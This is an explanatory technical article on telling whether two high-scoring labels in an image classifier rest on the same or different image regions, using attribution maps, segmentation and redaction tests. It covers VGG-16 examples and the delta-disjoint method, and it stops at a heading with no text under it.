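# Telling whether two competing labels in an image classifier rest on the same or different parts of the image

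## What two high scores for one image can mean

An image classifier uses the pixels of a picture to compute a score for every label on a fixed list. People usually take the label with the highest score as the classifier's answer. Often two labels score high for the same picture, and this can happen for two reasons.

*Peter Parker or Spiderman?* (Mummani, Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2024) gives two examples from VGG-16, a 2014 neural network that is still a common test case. For a photograph of a baseball player with a ball, the network gives "baseball" a score of 0.513 and "ballplayer" a score of 0.484. Both labels are right, since the photograph contains a ball and a player. For a photograph of a single dog, it gives "Rhodesian ridgeback" 0.6275 and "Labrador retriever" 0.1596. The dog is a ridgeback, so the second label is wrong. A person can easily see this difference by looking at the photographs,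 but can't tell it from the scores alone.

Knowing whether the two labels rest on the same region of the image or on different ones helps in deciding whether to believe both. Someone who tags a photo archive automatically would want to keep "baseball" and "ballplayer" but drop one of the two breeds. Mummani and colleagues conclude that if one thing in the image drives both labels, confidence that both are correct should fall, and it makes sense to check with a more capable model or a human.

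Mummani and colleagues posed the question in this form in October 2024 and knew of no earlier technique designed to answer it. Their paper gives its venue as ATTRIB, a workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2024. The conference's website lists the paper with its abstract, and the workshop's page there, *Attributing Model Behavior at Scale (ATTRIB)* by Nguyen, Malladi and colleagues, gives the date of the event as 14 December.

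### From logits to a ranked list

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw number per label, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into scores:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of label $i$, $p_i$ is its score and $m$ is the number of labels. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores sum to 1. The ratio of two scores depends only on the gap between their logits, since $p_a/p_b = e^{z_a - z_b}$. The scores above imply that the logit for "baseball" is about 0.06 higher than the logit for "ballplayer", and the logit for "Rhodesian ridgeback" is about 1.37 higher than the logit for "Labrador retriever".

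Because the scores for all labels add up to 1, a higher score for one label leaves less for the others, even when the image contains both objects. A photograph that clearly shows a ball and a player cannot give each label 0.9. "Baseball" and "ballplayer" together already take 0.997 and leave 0.003 for the other 998 labels, so these two scores are about as high as two nearly equal scores can be. A score of 0.484 therefore does not mean a 48% chance that a ballplayer is in the picture. The same limit applies to medical scans. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026) describes a network for eye scans that converts four logits into scores for three kinds of retinal abnormality and "normal". If a scan showed signs of two abnormalities, their scores still could not add up to more than 1.

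A top-k list contains the k labels with the highest scores, in order. The ImageNet challenge, an annual competition that began in 2010, did much to popularise k = 5. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes its classification task: each photograph has one correct label out of 1,000, a program submits a list of labels, and the organisers judge the list by the label that matches best. A program could name other things in the photograph without penalty, or list several dog breeds for one dog and be marked correct if any of them was right. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, interprets the popularity of top-5 accuracy as a tacit admission that one label per image is too few, and adds that the measure cannot be used to find which part of the image supports any of the five labels. His example is a photograph in which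 "garden spider" and "spider web" both score high.

The organisers also chose the 1,000 labels so that none is an ancestor of another in WordNet, the hierarchy of English nouns behind ImageNet. For example, the list includes dog breeds but not "dog", which would be a correct second label for any Labrador retriever. Two labels for one object are therefore normally rivals. But the rule covers only the WordNet hierarchy, so it cannot exclude every case in which two labels correctly describe the same object.

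### Why one label per image leaves the pair ambiguous

A classifier learns from images that each come with a single label. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, usually $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the score of the label supplied. Suppose that many training photographs look much alike to the network, and that a fraction $q$ of them carry label A while the rest carry label B. The average penalty on these photographs is

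$$-q \ln p_A - (1-q)\ln p_B,$$

which is smallest at $p_A = q$ and $p_B = 1-q$. Training thus pushes the network to split its score in the proportions in which the labels fell.

The penalty doesn't depend on why the labels differed. Every photograph might show a ball and a player, with half labeled "baseball" and half "ballplayer". Or every photograph might show one brown dog, with ridgebacks in half of them and Labradors in the other half. The best split between the two labels is the same in both cases. Two high scores can therefore mean "both are present" or "it is one of the two". A more accurate network of the same kind would not remove this ambiguity, because it comes from the training signal.

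Karjauv isolated the "both are present" case by generating images with three to five geometric symbols each, drawn from 20 classes, and picking one visible symbol at random as the label. A convolutional network and a transformer, both trained from scratch on these images, reached about 26% accuracy. That is close to the best possible on this measure, although it would normally look like failure. A program that always names a visible symbol will match the label 1/3, 1/4 or 1/5 of the time, depending on how many symbols the image contains, and these average 26.1%.

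### Attribution maps

If we can't tell the two cases apart from the scores, the next step is to find out which pixels each score depends on. An attribution map shows how important each pixel is for one chosen label. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau et al., 2022) defines an attribution method as a function of a model, an image and an output class. Because the class is an input, "baseball" and "ballplayer" each get their own map.

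Mummani and colleagues use a method called integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced. It needs a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, usually an all-black one. For the pixel value $x_i$ of the actual image $x$, the attribution is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha,$$

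where $F$ is the score of the chosen label. In words: start from the black image and fade the photograph in gradually, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. At every stage of the fade, measure how steeply the label's score would respond to a small change in this one pixel value. Average these slopes over the whole fade, then multiply by the distance the pixel value has travelled.

The attributions for all pixel values add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the label's score on the photograph minus its score on the black image. The black image scores close to zero for most labels, so the "baseball" map in effect divides the score of 0.513 among the pixels, some of which can receive negative amounts. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of $F(x) - F(x')$.

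Taking the slope only at the finished photograph, without the fade, can miss an input that raised the score. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so a method based on that slope alone would give $x$ no credit, although $x$ is the only thing that moved the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients averages a slope of 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, then multiplies the resulting 1/2 by the distance of 2 to get the correct total of 1. A classifier that already gives a label a very high probability is often on a similar flat stretch.

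The result still depends partly on convention. The straight fade from black is one of many possible paths, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes the general method, which allows any of them. Using another path, or averaging over several, keeps the total the same but can change how it is divided among pixels. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole change to $x_1$, while a method from the economics of cost-sharing attributes half to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". There is also no set of correct attributions to compare with, as Gevaert and colleagues point out, so a plausible map may still be a poor account of what the network computed.

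Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the network's last convolutional layer, a stack of small grids that each show where a visual feature occurs in the image. It weights each grid by how strongly the chosen label's logit responds to it on average, adds the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values. For VGG-16, the result is a coarse heatmap of 14 × 14 cells. On a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, the "tiger cat" map covers the cat and the "boxer" map covers the dog.

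### Segments and redaction

Single pixels are hard to use as evidence because attribution maps tend to be speckled, and nobody can check a claim about thousands of scattered dots. A segmentation program divides the image into connected pieces, called segments, which tend to follow visible boundaries such as the outline of a ball or a sleeve. Mummani and colleagues use the Segment Anything Model (SAM), released in 2023, and the segmentation does not depend on any label. They average the attribution values inside each segment and rank the segments from most to least important for a given label.

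Redaction tests the ranking by replacing the pixels of a chosen region with a fixed value, usually zero, and running the classifier again. Mummani and colleagues illustrated the procedure on a photograph of a vizsla, a Hungarian hunting dog. They computed the integrated gradients for "vizsla" on VGG-16, ranked the segments and redacted the top 25%, which reduced the score for "vizsla" to 0.010.

Before the segmentation software existed, Zeiler and Fergus had already used this idea, covering patches of an image with a grey square and recording how the output changed. Redaction adds a repeatable test to an attribution map. Anyone with the image, the network and the list of redacted pixels can run the classifier once and see whether the score drops, without trusting the method that chose the pixels. Mummani and colleagues use this test to conclude that two labels rest on different regions if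 each can be suppressed by a redaction that doesn't suppress the other. They conclude that the labels rest on one region if a single redaction suppresses both and no such pair of redactions exists.

A drop in the score is good evidence but not conclusive. Gevaert and colleagues warn that masked images can fall outside the range of images the network learned from, and that its output on them may then be arbitrary. The experimenter also has to choose a fill value. Mummani and colleagues set the pixels to zero after a preprocessing step that, for VGG-16, subtracts the dataset's average colour, so the network receives a patch of average colour, although their illustrations show it as black.

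### Pixels, objects and truth

Three questions are easy to confuse: which pixels the classifier used, how many objects the image contains, and which labels are true. Attribution and redaction give direct evidence only about the first. Conclusions about the other two need further argument.

A classifier may use pixels outside the object it names. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, pixels on the leaf stood out as well. Two separate regions can also belong to one object. For example, the scores for "car wheel" and "grille" could depend on different parts of a single car. Counting objects requires someone to mark them. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that the ImageNet challenge treated this separately from naming objects. The classification task required only labels, the localisation task also required a box around one instance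 of each, and the detection task required a box around every instance of every target category.

Two labels can rest on separate regions without both being true. In one example from Mummani and colleagues, VGG-16 ranked "moving van" among its top five labels for an image with no moving van. Their test still found separate regions for "moving van" and the label paired with it, which they list as a limitation. A shared region is slightly more informative about truth, because two rival names for one object cannot normally both be right. But it does not show which name is right, if either is. We know from ImageNet's own label that the dog is a ridgeback.

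The same image can contain both cases. Mummani and colleagues ran another network, Inception-v3, on a photograph of a spider and a bee. "Garden spider" and "bee" appeared to rest on different regions, while "garden spider" and "barn spider" appeared to rest on the same one. The regions can also depend on the network. When they repeated the vizsla procedure on ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, the redacted regions differed from model to model. A result therefore applies only to the pair of labels, image and classifier tested.

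## Screwdriver or syringe: why one heatmap per label does not settle it

One way to compare two labels is to compute an attribution map for each and check whether the bright areas coincide. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where the maps barely differ. GoogleNet, an ImageNet classifier published in 2015, gives a photograph of a screwdriver a score of 0.49 for "screwdriver" and 0.38 for "syringe", and the Grad-CAM maps for the two labels are almost identical. For a second photograph of a screwdriver, the order is reversed, with "syringe" at 0.50 and "screwdriver" at 0.38. Xie and colleagues remark that someone given the maps and the labels separately would find it virtually impossible to match them, and their user study supports this.

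The two maps show a reader that the network has two competing labels for the image and that Grad-CAM marks the same place for both. They do not establish that both labels are guesses about one object. For the screwdriver this is true, but we know it from looking at the photograph.

The same inference fails on another photograph in the same paper, which shows a computer keyboard and a mouse. Xie and colleagues computed separate Grad-CAM maps for "computer keyboard" and "mouse" on ResNet-50. These maps are also very similar, even though the labels correctly name two different objects. The network may use the keyboard and the mouse together as evidence for each label, in which case the maps show the right pixels and are misleading only about which object each label names. Or Grad-CAM may be too coarse to show a real difference. We can't tell which from the maps alone.

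### Two maps and one removal

Whether two labels share their evidence depends on how removing one region affects both of them. Each attribution map covers only one label, so two separate maps may not show this.

A toy case shows why. It is an invented example, not one from the literature, and it describes no real network. Suppose an image has two regions, A and B, and each of two labels has an output of either 1 or 0. (Softmax scores could not both be 1, but the argument doesn't depend on that.) We measure the importance of a region by its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. Starting from a blank image, add the regions one at a time, note how much the label's output rises when the region in question arrives, and average this rise over all possible orders. With two regions there are only two orders, so the value of A is

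$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(AB) - v(B)\big],$$

where $v(A)$ is the label's output when only A is visible, $v(AB)$ is its output when both regions are visible, and $v(\varnothing)$ is its output on the blank image.

In model N, both labels need A and B. Then $v(AB) = 1$ and the other three values are 0, so $\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1) = 0.5$. In model M, label 1 also needs both regions, but either region is enough for label 2. For label 2, $\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 0.5$. By symmetry, region B also gets 0.5 in every case.

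| | Map (A, B) | Output, nothing removed | Output, A removed | Output, A and B removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model N, label 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model N, label 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model M, label 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model M, label 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four maps are the same, but removing A turns off both labels in N and only label 1 in M. The Shapley value is an average, and it is the same whether a region is necessary for a label or another region can replace it.

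Integrated gradients also cannot distinguish "needs both" from "needs either". Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ run from 0 (black) to 1 (fully visible), and write "needs both" as $x_A x_B$ and "needs either" as $x_A + x_B - x_A x_B$. At stage $\alpha$ of the fade from black, the slope with respect to $x_A$ is $\alpha$ for the first function and $1-\alpha$ for the second. Both slopes average to 0.5 over the fade, so the two functions give the same attributions.

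The example is limited because the test that Mummani and colleagues propose would count both models as cases of one shared region, since we can't silence label 2 and spare label 1 in either model. With only two regions, labels that rest on separate regions can't have identical Shapley maps. If removing A leaves label 1 with at most 20% of its output and removing B leaves it with at least 80%, then the formula gives A at least 0.8 of the credit for label 1. B likewise gets at least 0.8 of the credit for label 2, so the two maps must differ.

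With six regions this protection is gone. Suppose label 1 requires at least one region from each of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. Every region plays the same role, so each has a Shapley value of 1/6. If label 2 follows the same rule, removing regions 1 and 2 turns off both labels. Suppose instead that label 2 requires at least one region from each of {3, 5}, {1, 4} and {2, 6}. Each region still has a Shapley value of 1/6 for label 2, but removing regions 1 and 2 turns off only label 1, and removing regions 3 and 5 turns off only label 2. The same pair of maps is therefore equally consistent with the labels resting on the same or different parts of the image. No real photograph will be this evenly balanced, but the example only requires parts that can stand in for each other, as the wheels of a car can.

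### How much overlap is enough

Real maps are rarely identical or completely separate, so anyone who compares them needs a rule for how much overlap counts as "the same region". Xie and colleagues considered grouping labels whose maps overlap substantially, but they report that they found it difficult to set a threshold that suits all cases. The two photographs above suggest why, since a threshold low enough to group "screwdriver" with "syringe" would probably also group "keyboard" with "mouse". Xie and colleagues turned instead to a method that doesn't compare maps.

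In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) measured the overlap on a larger scale. They sampled 1,000 validation images for each network and kept those whose highest-scoring label was correct. For each of these images, they computed one map for that label and one for the runner-up, kept the brightest 5% of pixels in each map, and calculated what share of these pixels the two maps had in common. They tested whether the median share was below 50%, which is a lenient requirement because two random selections of 5% of the pixels would share only 5% on average.

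The table gives their results on ImageNet for Grad-CAM and four of its variants. "Yes" means that the median overlap was significantly below 50%.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | ConvNeXt | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, final normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Grad-CAM++ | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| LayerCAM | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Ablation-CAM | no | no | no | yes | no |
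| Score-CAM | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

The top two ImageNet labels for an image are often rival names for one object, such as "ridgeback" and "Labrador" for the same dog, and good maps for those labels should overlap. Williamson and colleagues nevertheless treat high overlap as a defect of the maps. Their experiment doesn't separate such pairs from pairs like "baseball" and "ballplayer", which name different objects, so we can't tell from its overlap figures how often the maps were wrong.

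The last two columns are harder to explain away because they come from the same network, DenseNet-201, and differ only in the layer from which the maps were read. At the last convolution, all five methods produce distinct maps. At the final normalisation layer, just before the network pools its features, only Score-CAM does. Williamson and colleagues connect this with how many of the layer's channels respond to a picture. Fewer than 20 respond for a typical class at the convolution, while nearly all of them, around 1,050, respond at the normalisation layer. Whatever the cause, reading the maps from another layer changed whether they overlapped, even though the classifier's evidence for its labels stayed the same.

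The overlap also depends on the share of pixels kept. When Williamson and colleagues raised that share from 5% to 15% for their own method, also called CASE, the overlap rose on all four networks. An overlap threshold is therefore meaningful only for a fixed method, network, layer and share of pixels, and someone still has to calibrate it on pairs whose status is already known.

CASE passes the 50% test on every network, but this isn't evidence that the labels use different regions. To remove what the labels share, the method averages the gradients of the three labels that the network most often confuses with the target, then removes the component along this average from the target's gradient. Two breeds competing for one dog could therefore get well-separated maps even if the network relies on the same parts of the dog for both.

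### Scores or logits

Whoever draws a map also has to choose which number it explains, the label's score or its logit. The choice matters a great deal when two labels are both high. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive how a score responds to a small change in an input value $x$. Rearranged slightly, their formula is

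$$\frac{\partial p_a}{\partial x} = p_a \sum_{j \neq a} p_j \left( \frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x} \right).$$

So a pixel gets credit for label $a$ only to the extent that it raises the logit of $a$ more than the logits of the rival labels, each weighted by its score. "Screwdriver" scores 0.49 and its rivals total 0.51, of which "syringe" accounts for 0.38. About three quarters of what the formula subtracts in the "screwdriver" map is therefore evidence for "syringe".

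This affects shared evidence most. Suppose a patch of the image raises the logits of "screwdriver" and "syringe" equally and affects no other logit. Its effect on the "screwdriver" score is a quarter of what it would be if it raised "screwdriver" alone, because the labels it doesn't raise hold 0.13 of the total score instead of 0.51. For "baseball" and "ballplayer", which leave only 0.003 for all other labels, the effect falls below 1% of what it would be for one label alone. A region that supports both labels therefore nearly vanishes from both maps. What remains in one map is nearly the negative of what remains in the other, since almost every gain for one label is a loss for the other. Integrated gradients of a score average these slopes along the fade from black, so they contain the same mixture, with weights that change along the fade.

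Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, observed this on real images. They repeated Wang and Wang's 2022 experiments with a version of VGG-16 trained to tell 200 kinds of birds apart. In photographs where the second-ranked label scored above 0.1, the logit maps of the top two species were similar and differed mainly in intensity, whereas the maps of the scores were almost complementary. If a photograph shows one bird, the two species names are competing labels for the same animal, but someone who compared the score maps would see two separate regions.

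Score maps do show what tips the balance between two labels, though. Eriksson and colleagues checked this by blurring everything except the parts that a map marked as positive. On the original photographs, the second label held on average 28.8% of the combined score of the top two. Its share rose to 46.1% when they kept the positive parts of its logit map from Grad-CAM, and to 75.9% when they kept those of its score map. The score map is clearly the better tool for finding what makes the network choose one species over the other, but it removes the evidence we need to tell whether both labels depend on the same bird.

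It is therefore better to compare maps of logits. Grad-CAM in its original form uses logits, but Lerma and Lucas found implementations that use scores, so the code is worth checking. They recommend logits for Grad-CAM, because the slope of a score approaches zero as the score approaches 1, and scores for methods such as integrated gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that maps of logits locate a class better, but that the difference shrinks as the number of classes grows. Having many classes doesn't help much when two labels dominate, because the weights in the formula are the rivals' scores, and a single rival at 0.38 has the same weight among 1,000 classes as among ten.

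Logit maps have their own weakness, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the scores unchanged, so the scores don't fully determine the logits. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) proves that when each map's cells add up to its label's logit, adding any one pattern to the maps of all the labels also leaves the scores unchanged. In an image with two cells, for example, label 1 might have the map (4, 0) and label 2 the map (0, 4), which don't overlap. Adding (10, 0) to every label's map turns these two into (14, 0) and (10, 4), which both peak in the first cell, but no score changes because every logit rises by 10.

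*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect by altering a working classifier so that one corner of its last pooling layer strongly affects every logit by the same amount. The change badly distorted the Grad-CAM maps of the logits, which should have located a soccer ball, but left the softmax scores and their maps unchanged. Because the network was deliberately altered, the experiment doesn't show how large such common patterns are in ordinary networks. But the usual training penalty depends only on the softmax scores, so it doesn't directly discourage these patterns.

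Setpal and Liu recommend subtracting one logit map from the other, which cancels any common pattern. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) likewise attributes the gap between two logits rather than either logit alone. Xie and colleagues also subtract maps, and for the first screwdriver photograph the result highlights the handle for "screwdriver" and the shaft for "syringe". However, subtraction also cancels real evidence that the labels share. If both labels have the map (5, 0), the difference is (0, 0), the same as if neither label had any evidence in the image. Separate maps therefore keep the shared evidence but may contain an arbitrary common pattern, while subtraction removes both. Redaction avoids this particular trade-off because it compares scores before and after a removal, and a common shift has no effect on scores.

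### Where separate maps do work

Separate maps can still help when two labels belong to different objects some distance apart. Even Grad-CAM's coarse maps often separate such labels, as they did for the cat and the boxer dog. A more direct way to get distinct maps is to train a second network to produce them.

*What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) introduces such a network, called the Explainer. It takes an image and returns one mask per label, with values between 0 (hide this pixel) and 1 (keep it). During training, the classifier under study stays frozen and receives the image twice, once through the combined masks of the image's correct labels and once through the inverse of that combination. The training loss is low when the classifier still predicts the correct labels in the first case and is as uncertain as possible in the second. Further loss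 terms keep the masks small and smooth.

Stalder and colleagues then tested how specific the masks were, using VGG-16 retrained on VOC-2007, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of objects. On images that contain a cat, the mean score for "cat" was 72.8% without a mask. It fell to 60.6% when the classifier was given only what the Explainer's "cat" mask left visible, and to 6.3% with the "dog" mask. Grad-CAM also did fairly well, with 43.7% for its "cat" mask and 9.0% for its "dog" mask. RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image and records how the score changes, gave 49.6% and 41.9%, so its "dog" mask left most of the evidence for "cat" in view.

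This is good evidence that a method can produce a distinct mask for each label, but weaker evidence about two competing labels. The test applied the "dog" mask to every image with a cat, even when the image had no dog or the classifier didn't give "dog" a high score. The 20 classes also include no rival breeds, and the classifier learned from images labeled with every class they contain, so it had less of the ambiguity that comes from one label per image.

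The Explainer's training raises a further doubt, because it uses the correct labels to decide which masks must preserve the classifier's answer and penalises the area of the masks for all other labels. On a photograph of a ridgeback, this penalty pushes the "Labrador retriever" mask to be small, even if the classifier's score for that label comes from the whole dog. Stalder and colleagues made this choice deliberately, and it suits a classifier that is nearly always right on its training images. But a wrong label with a high score could have a distinct mask only because the label is wrong.

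Heatmaps are still useful in the removal test, which uses them to rank the segments and propose a region to redact. The test then accepts or rejects that region based on the classifier's scores after the redaction. A poor map can't make an unsuccessful redaction pass, but it may slow the search or make it miss a region that exists. When the search finds no separate regions, there is therefore a real risk that it missed them. Mummani and colleagues also describe a variant of the search that uses no attribution values.

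Two clearly separated logit maps are a good reason to expect that the labels rest on different regions, and two matching maps are a reason to suspect that they share one. Neither result is enough on its own, so checking it still requires removing a region and seeing how both labels' scores change.

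## Baseball and ballplayer: testing for separate regions

Mummani and colleagues state their test for separate regions in three definitions, each of which builds on the one before.

### The definitions

Treat the image $I$ as a list of $n$ numbers. VGG-16 takes 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, so $n$ is 150,528. Choose a set $S$ of positions in this list and a fill value $v$. The S-redaction of $I$ is the image $I_S$ with

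$$(I_S)_i = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } i \in S \\ I_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is the redaction described earlier, with $v = 0$ unless Mummani and colleagues state otherwise. They overwrite a pixel's three colour values together.

Now write $f_l(I)$ for the score of label $l$ on image $I$. The set $S$ is a δ-attribution for $l$ if

$$f_l(I_S) \le \delta\, f_l(I).$$

At δ = 0.2, the redaction has to reduce the label's score to a fifth of its original value or less, which for "baseball" means from 0.513 to at most 0.1026. A δ-attribution is a set of pixels without weights, and it need not be small. Blanking the whole photograph would suppress almost any label with a high score, so we learn little from a δ-attribution alone about where the evidence lies.

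The definition of δ-disjoint adds that the other label must survive. Two labels with original scores $p_1$ and $p_2$ are δ-disjoint if there are two sets $S_1$ and $S_2$, with no position in common, such that

$$f_1(I_{S_1}) \le \delta p_1 \quad\text{and}\quad f_2(I_{S_1}) \ge (1-\delta)\,p_2,$$
$$f_2(I_{S_2}) \le \delta p_2 \quad\text{and}\quad f_1(I_{S_2}) \ge (1-\delta)\,p_1.$$

At δ = 0.2, redacting $S_1$ must leave label 1 with at most 20% of its score and label 2 with at least 80%, and redacting $S_2$ must do the reverse. Mummani and colleagues allow any δ from 0 to 0.5. Above 0.5 the two thresholds would cross, so at δ = 0.6 a label that kept half its score would count as both suppressed and preserved. Raising δ loosens all four conditions, so a pair that fails at 0.2 may pass at 0.4.

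The two sets of pixels are the certificate. A reader can check it by confirming that the sets share no pixel, then running the classifier on the original image and on each of the two redacted ones. The definition only requires that two such sets exist, so one valid certificate is enough to show that it is met. A search that fails to find a certificate doesn't prove that none exists.

### From pixels to ranked segments

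Trying every combination is infeasible, even with segments in place of pixels. Each of the $k$ segments can go into $S_1$, $S_2$ or neither, which gives $3^k$ combinations, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$ for 100 segments. Mummani and colleagues therefore use attribution maps to decide which segments to try first. They compute integrated gradients for each label and, separately, segment the image with SAM.

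SAM takes a prompt, such as a point in the image, and returns a mask, the set of pixels that belong with that point. A point on a shirt could stand for the shirt or for the person wearing it. In *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) therefore have the model return three masks for one point, for a whole, a part and a subpart, since nested objects are rarely more than three deep. To segment an image automatically, they prompt the model with a grid of 32 × 32 points. They keep the masks that the model rates as reliable and that barely change when they move the cutoff for including a pixel, then remove duplicates. On their collection of 11 million photographs, this left about 100 masks per image.

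Many of those masks are nested, as a glove's mask might be inside a player's. The test needs segments that don't overlap, or the same pixels could end up in both $S_1$ and $S_2$. Mummani and colleagues do not explain how they flatten the nested masks, although this can affect the result. If the player and the glove form one segment, no redaction can remove the glove alone. Splitting that segment keeps every combination that was possible before and adds new ones. Finer segments can therefore turn a failed search into a δ-disjoint verdict, but a complete search over them would still find any pair of regions that coarser segments allowed.

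The next step is to average the attribution values within each segment, much as Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) do in *XRAI*. They found that integrated gradients can be erratic for single pixels but still reliable for regions. In a simulation with two-pixel images, they used functions whose output dropped sharply when either pixel changed. Integrated gradients sometimes gave one pixel an attribution of zero, but the two attributions always summed to 1. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" had both positive and negative pixels, but the total was positive over the cat and negative over the dog.

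XRAI segments an image six times at different levels of detail, which produces many overlapping segments. It then starts with an empty selection $M$ and keeps adding the segment $s$ with the highest attribution per unit of new area,

$$g_s = \frac{1}{\text{area}(s \setminus M)} \sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i,$$

where $A_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ and $s \setminus M$ is the part of the segment not yet selected. The order in which segments join the selection is their ranking. When segments don't overlap, $s \setminus M$ is just $s$ and the formula becomes a plain average, which is the quantity that Mummani and colleagues use.

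Some evidence suggests that ranking regions works better than ranking pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues blurred photographs, sharpened the areas that each method ranked highest and measured how quickly the original label's score recovered. On ResNet-50, the area under the resulting curve was 0.749 for XRAI, 0.515 for integrated gradients with a black baseline, and 0.760 for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth. The experiment restored regions instead of removing them and did not use SAM, so it supports the ranking step only indirectly.

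Kapishnikov and colleagues also noticed that a black baseline gives black pixels no credit, however important they are. On a photograph of a black beetle, integrated gradients missed the middle of the beetle and marked bright background instead. XRAI avoids this by combining a black baseline with a white one. With only the black baseline, a dark cap or glove could rank too low, and the search would reach it late or not at all.

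### Dividing the segments between two labels

Each segment now has two averages, one per label. They aren't directly comparable, because one label's attributions may run higher than the other's across the whole image. Mummani and colleagues therefore divide each value by the highest value that any segment has for the same label:

$$\hat a_l(s) = \frac{a_l(s)}{\max_t a_l(t)}.$$

Each segment is assigned to the label for which this normalised value is higher, and ties are broken using the surrounding segments. The table shows an example with four segments and invented attribution values.

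| Segment | "Baseball", raw | "Ballplayer", raw | "Baseball", normalised | "Ballplayer", normalised | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.17 | "baseball" |
| Glove | 5 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | "ballplayer" |
| Jersey | 2 | 6 | 0.20 | 1.00 | "ballplayer" |
| Grass | 1 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | "baseball" |

The glove has a higher raw value for "baseball", but it is assigned to "ballplayer" because its value relative to each label's best segment is higher for "ballplayer".

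The program then blanks the segments in the "baseball" set one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and runs the classifier after each step. It stops when "baseball" has fallen to 20% of its original score while "ballplayer" is still at 80% or more of its own. The blanked segments form $S_1$. The same procedure on the "ballplayer" set, with the labels swapped, gives $S_2$. The two regions cannot overlap because they come from separate sets. Starting with the highest-ranked segments tends to keep both regions small.

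On a MacBook Pro with an M1 Pro chip, segmentation took 127 seconds per image, attribution 64 seconds per pair of labels, and dividing and redacting 15 seconds. Testing a second pair of labels on the same photograph can reuse the segmentation, so it takes about 80 seconds instead of 206.

The early division can make the search miss a redaction that works. In the invented table, the redaction for "baseball" can never include the glove. If the glove alone is enough to keep the "baseball" label, the search fails, even if blanking both the ball and the glove would remove that label and the jersey would be enough to keep "ballplayer".

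Mummani and colleagues describe a variant that postpones dividing the segments between the labels. For each label, it considers all the segments and blanks them in that label's own order until the thresholds are met. The two resulting regions may share segments, which the variant then either discards or reassigns one at a time to the label for which they matter more. This takes 16 seconds, about the same as the main method.

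Mummani and colleagues write that the last step makes the regions satisfy the definition, but it only guarantees that they don't overlap. Taking a segment out of $S_1$ restores part of the image, and label 1 may recover with it. Suppose that label 1 survives as long as segment A or B is visible, and label 2 survives as long as B or C is visible. Blanking A and B suppresses only label 1, and blanking B and C suppresses only label 2. Both redactions work, but each needs B, so no choice of separate regions can succeed here. Anyone using this variant should therefore run the classifier again on the final regions. Mummani and colleagues describe such a check for their slower method, which doesn't use attribution values and takes 900 seconds.

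### The baseball photograph

On VGG-16, Mummani and colleagues blanked the photograph's "baseball" segments in order. At the 19th redaction, "baseball" had fallen from 0.513 to 0.098 and "ballplayer" had risen from 0.484 to 0.797. With δ = 0.2, the two conditions on $S_1$ are

$$0.098 \le 0.2 \times 0.513 = 0.1026,$$
$$0.797 \ge 0.8 \times 0.484 = 0.3872.$$

Both conditions hold. "Baseball" kept 19.1% of its score, just under the limit, as expected from a search that stops at the first success. "Ballplayer" is far above its threshold.

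The redaction of $S_2$ must also pass, with "ballplayer" at 0.0968 or less and "baseball" at 0.4104 or more. Mummani and colleagues found a region that does this too, so they count the pair as δ-disjoint.

### How softmax weakens the "spared" condition

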